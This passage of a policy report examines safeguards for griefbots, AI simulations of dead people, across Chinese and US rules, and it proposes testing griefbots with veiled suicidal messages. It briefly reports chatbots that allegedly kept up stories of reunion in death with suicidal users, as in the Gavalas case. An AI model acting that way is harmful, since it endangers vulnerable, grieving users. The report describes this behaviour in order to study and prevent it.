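China's highest court also addressed imitation of the dead in an opinion on AI disputes published on 7 September 2026. Close relatives can sue if someone makes or uses a virtual likeness of a dead person without authorisation and damages the person's name, image or reputation, according to the text quoted in state television's report, 央视新闻's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026). Megan Garcia found chatbots of her dead son made by strangers, and a Chinese mother in her position might be able to use this rule. An AI company is also liable if it fails to act promptly after the rights holder complains about infringing output, as 刘 (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*.

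However, the opinion protects the dead person's reputation, and a griefbot could portray a dead man favorably while harming his widow. The opinion would also be awkward to apply if the widow wanted the simulation and the man's sister objected.

A separate Chinese draft covers "digital humans", virtual figures that look human. AFP's *Checking risks from AI avatars* (2026) describes one such figure, an avatar that Zhang Xinyu commissioned of her father after he died of cancer. The draft requires anyone who uses a person's sensitive data to build a digital human to get that person's separate consent, according to 环球网's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务*. The regulator closed its consultation on 6 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists no final version.

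### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

Reminders that the companion is an AI are meant to keep people from forgetting this and becoming too attached. They cost little to add, and a regulator can easily check that they appear.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use media and technology, question the value of reminding users that a chatbot isn't human in a commentary in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence does not currently support the idea that people would be less attached if they remembered they were talking to a chatbot. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them, and they may find a reminder reassuring. The Soulmate users who mourned their companions also knew they had been talking to chatbots.

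The two researchers think reminders could do harm as well. A user who gets comfort from a companion may already be sad that it isn't human, and a reminder brings that sadness back. University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Campos-Castillo on the most serious risk, which is that some users who are told their companion is "not reachable in this reality" may think of leaving this reality to join it. She notes that a young person who died by suicide said in a final message that they wanted to join the chatbot.

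That message shows that a user can have the wish, as the court cases also suggest, but it doesn't show that a reminder caused it. The commentary reports no experiment in which reminders made anyone worse. It says the risk probably depends on the conversation, and is greater when a lonely person is looking for support than in a less emotional chat. It calls finding the best way to remind people "a critical research priority".

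An opinion article in Undark (2025) recommends nearly the opposite, frequent reminders throughout emotionally sensitive conversations. That recommendation isn't based on a trial either. Until someone runs one, it seems sensible to give reminders at quiet moments and in plain words, such as "This is an AI program". A company should avoid wording that suggests the companion is in another world.

A griefbot raises a further problem because its user may be avoiding the fact of the death. The hypothetical widow set up the program herself, so no reasonable person in her position would think it was human, and SB 243 therefore does not require a notice saying it isn't. New York's daily notice would tell her something she already knows, and she would probably stop reading it within a week. If the cognitive-behavioural model is right, a sentence acknowledging that her husband has died would do more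 to counter any avoidance, but it could also hurt her much more. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to either wording and compare their distress that evening and their use of the griefbot a month later.

### Leaving the role

A chatbot can also stop playing its character when death or suicide comes up. The Undark article proposes that a system tone down its replies at signs of self-harm, despair or psychosis, stop mirroring delusions, and direct the user to human support. To do this reliably, a company could have a second program monitor the conversation. The model playing a dead husband is instructed to answer as he would, while the second program would only have to judge whether the user is in danger and interrupt if she is.

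Neither New York's suicide provision nor SB 243 expressly requires a chatbot to break character. China's ban comes closer because it also covers hints at suicide. A character that writes "I'm waiting for you" to a suicidal user has arguably hinted at suicide without mentioning death.

Some companies treat fiction about suicide differently for adults and teenagers. In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult who wants to write a story depicting a suicide, but that it would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing. The rule for adults makes sense for a novelist but is hard to apply to a griefbot. A widow talking to a simulation of her husband is an adult taking part in a kind of fiction, but she takes part as herself, so her character's suicide would be her own.

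OpenAI's older policy on simulating private individuals required either consent or a clear label, but a labeled griefbot can still tell a story about reuniting after death.

If a griefbot stops speaking as a widow's husband just after she has admitted something frightening, she may feel that he has walked out on her. It could instead stay in character and have him urge her to ring her sister, which might persuade her more than a safety notice would. But that would strengthen her impression that he is somewhere watching over her, and the same voice might later say something harmful. On balance, it seems safer for the program to stop playing him, explain why and keep talking to her as itself.

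The program should also stay out of character for some time. In the Gavalas case, Google says Gemini referred the user to a crisis hotline many times, while his father alleges that the story about joining Gemini in death continued.

### Referral to a crisis line or a person

New York and California both require companies to refer a user to a crisis service when the user expresses suicidal thoughts. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) gives the 988 hotline as an example. The referral helps only if the user contacts the service, and neither law requires the company to find out whether users do.

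From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many referrals they issued and what protocols they use, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The counts will be hard to interpret, because a company that issues twice as many referrals as another may have more users in distress, better detection, or a filter that flags any mention of a funeral. It would be more useful to know how many users opened the link, how many reached a counsellor, and how they were the next day.

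China requires users to give details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact when they register. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If a user's life is clearly in danger, the company must intervene and promptly notify the guardian or contact.

The internet regulator's earlier draft (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide. The final rules let the company choose the form of help. A human could notice things that software misses, but a service with millions of users would need trained staff at all hours.

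Alerting a relative could save someone who would never ring a hotline, but it could also stop people from confiding in the chatbot. Mourners who fear that others will notice their anxiety, like some of the patients Baker and colleagues studied, may be the least willing to write to a chatbot that might tell their family. The contact on file could also be the wrong person, such as a husband who has since died, so an app for bereaved people should check for that.

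### Age limits

China bans companies from offering minors virtual relatives or partners (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026). Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any other humanlike service. The fictional app Paren't, in which a dying mother trains a simulation of herself for her eight-year-old son, would be illegal there even though both parents agreed.

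SB 243 allows minors to use companion chatbots but requires extra notices and limits on sexual content. In September 2026 California added a set of laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). New York's senators have considered a ban on unsafe features for minors (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*). Character.ai announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18.

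The main arguments for an age limit on griefbots are that children cannot consent and that a young child may take a promise to meet again literally. No study has compared bereaved children with and without a griefbot, so nobody knows how much harm a ban prevents or whether it deprives some children of comfort. A ban also works only if the company knows which users are children. SB 243's extra protections apply only to users the company knows are minors, which gives companies little reason to check users' ages, while China requires companies to take effective measures to identify minors.

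An age limit does not protect adults such as Gavalas, who was 36. The Chinese draft would also have barred simulations of an elderly user's relatives. The final version dropped this ban and instead requires companies to guide older people in using such services safely, respond to their requests for help and warn them clearly about risks. This was probably the right decision, because older widows and widowers are among the people most likely to want a griefbot and age alone is a poor reason to refuse them one.

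### Screening before use

Hatherley and colleagues would exclude some patients from using griefbots in therapy, and a company could try something similar with a questionnaire at registration. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise China's rules for using too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable. They propose adding mental state as a factor and requiring a risk assessment before anyone uses such a service.

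Screening for prolonged grief disorder would produce many false alarms. Suppose a questionnaire identifies 90% of people who have the disorder and clears 90% of those who don't. At the rate found in representative samples, about 50 of every 1,000 bereaved customers would have it. The questionnaire would flag 45 of them, along with 95 of the other 950. About two thirds of the 140 people flagged would not have the disorder.

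Griefbots may attract people with more severe grief. If their users had the disorder at the 16% rate found among volunteers for grief studies, the same questionnaire would flag 144 people with the disorder and 84 without it. More than a third of those flagged would still be false alarms. A positive result would be a reasonable basis for offering someone a conversation with a counsellor but a poor one for refusing to serve them.

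The diagnosis also comes too late for some of those at greatest risk, because it requires at least six months of grief. A man whose brother died in a car crash last month would pass a screening for it, although a sudden death may make a strong bond riskier. A company could ask when and how the person died and suggest waiting if the loss was recent and violent, but no trial shows how long people should wait.

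Screening for a history of psychosis has a different weakness, because it can miss people having their first episode. Ms. A, who came to believe she could reach her dead brother, would have truthfully reported no earlier psychosis, but she had been going without sleep. A company might learn more by noticing that a user has been writing through the night than by asking once about her medical history.

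The most useful screening question may be the one in the Traumatic Grief Inventory about wanting to die in order to be with the dead person, since a reunion narrative would strengthen that wish. A company could ask it at registration and again every few months. A person should contact anyone who answers yes, since refusing them service could send them to a general-purpose chatbot, which is unlikely to ask about this.

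### Limits on use

China requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. The three-hour notices in California and New York serve a similar purpose, and California's notice to minors must suggest a break. These rules would prompt a notice for someone who stays in one conversation for five hours, but not for a widow who talks to her husband's griefbot for ten minutes every night.

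A daily cap on use could be more restrictive, but neither the dual process model nor the Oxford study of proximity-seeking specifies how many minutes to allow. A griefbot could instead skip a day each week and ask the user afterwards how the day went. If she spent it with a friend and hardly noticed the griefbot's absence, there is little reason to worry.

A limit can also make contact more precious, as it did for Joshua Barbeau, who rationed his conversations with a simulation of his late fiancée. A weekly cap would avoid the fear of running out for good, although users might start planning their week around it.

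### Retiring the griefbot

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that companies have a dignified procedure for retiring griefbots, perhaps with a digital funeral. Hatherley and colleagues' "soft goodbyes" would make retirement part of the plan from the beginning.

The evidence on retiring a griefbot is indirect. Studies of discontinued companions suggest that people need notice and a clear ending, and that some will rebuild the character elsewhere anyway. A griefbot's user has already lost the person once, so she may experience the shutdown as a second death. If she helps choose the date, she may instead experience it as the goodbye she never had the chance to say. That seems more likely when the person died suddenly, but so does the risk that she isn't ready to say goodbye.

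Companies should not write a simulation's farewell as a departure. If a simulated husband tells his widow that he has to go now and will see her on the other side, the company has given her a story about reunion after death on what may be one of the worst evenings of her year. The program could announce the ending in its own name. The widow could keep the messages her husband really wrote, with the generated ones stored separately so that she doesn't later confuse the two.

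Retiring a griefbot should also be optional in most cases. A family that uses one on anniversaries doesn't need an end date, and forcing one on them would cause a loss for no clear benefit. Asking users every six months whether they want to continue would suit more people. China's rules require companies to give advance notice when they end a service, but not to plan an ending for individual users.

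### Griefbots as medical devices

Lindemann proposed regulating griefbots as medical devices because of how they might affect mourners' grief and independence. Unlike the other safeguards, this would require a company to show that its product was safe and effective for a stated purpose before selling it. A regulator could also restrict the product to patients under a clinician's care.

Requiring that evidence would currently amount to a ban, because no company could produce it. A ban might still be justified if griefbots were clearly dangerous, but the research doesn't show that either.

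The proposal also has a loophole. American and European regulators decide whether software is a medical device mainly by the purpose its maker claims for it. A company that promises to treat prolonged grief would be covered, but one that offers to "keep memories alive" with the same software probably would not. China's rules have a similar gap, since only humanlike services that involve health care must also satisfy the health authorities. Under any of these definitions, a person can still paste a dead friend's messages into a general assistant.

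A narrower rule seems worth adopting, under which any company that claims its griefbot treats or prevents a grief disorder would have to run a randomised trial. The comparison group should also get someone or something to talk to, and the trial should follow people for at least a year and count those who drop out. Griefbots sold for remembrance would stay under consumer law and the suicide safeguards that apply to every companion AI.

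### An example: "I want to come home"

Suppose a 58-year-old widow has used a griefbot for five months. One night, after ten minutes of role-play, she writes that she is tired and wants to come home to her husband. She may mean that she misses the house they shared, which she has just sold, or that she wants to die.

| Safeguard | What it would do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Tell her that she is talking to an AI | She already knows, and it doesn't address what she may be planning |
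| Leaving the role | Stop the husband's voice and ask her what she means | The software takes "home" literally and the voice invites her in |
| Crisis referral | Give her a hotline number or, in China, alert her emergency contact if the danger is clear | Her message is too vague to trigger it, or she closes the notice and goes on with the story |
| Age limit | Nothing | She is an adult |
| Screening | Ask at registration whether she wants to die to be with him | She didn't feel that way five months ago |
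| Limit on use | Nothing | She has been online for only ten minutes |
| Planned retirement | End the griefbot before this night, if she had agreed to a date | She has rebuilt it elsewhere, or the approaching date is what upset her |
| Medical-device rules | Have a clinician follow her use of a tested product | She uses a general assistant that no regulator treats as a device |

The outcome depends mostly on whether the system recognises the sentence as a warning sign. New York requires companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the law doesn't define an expression of self-harm, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. A filter that searches for words such as "suicide" would miss her message. A program that analysed the whole evening's conversation might detect that she had also given away her cat and asked whether it hurts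 to die.

The program doesn't need to be certain that she is at risk before it asks about suicide. It could drop her husband's voice, tell her that it is an AI and isn't sure what she means by coming home, and ask directly whether she is thinking of ending her life. If she was talking about the house, the question causes an awkward moment. If she says yes, the program can give her the crisis line, ask who could be with her tonight, and help her write to that person. It should not return to her husband's voice that night, even if she begs it to.

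Researchers can test much of this without putting anyone at risk. They could write twenty versions of her message, from plain to veiled, and send each to a griefbot from a test account, sometimes after ten messages of role-play and sometimes after several hundred. Clinicians who didn't know which product had written the replies would then judge whether the griefbot detected the danger, stopped playing the husband, and stayed out of the role when the tester asked for him back.
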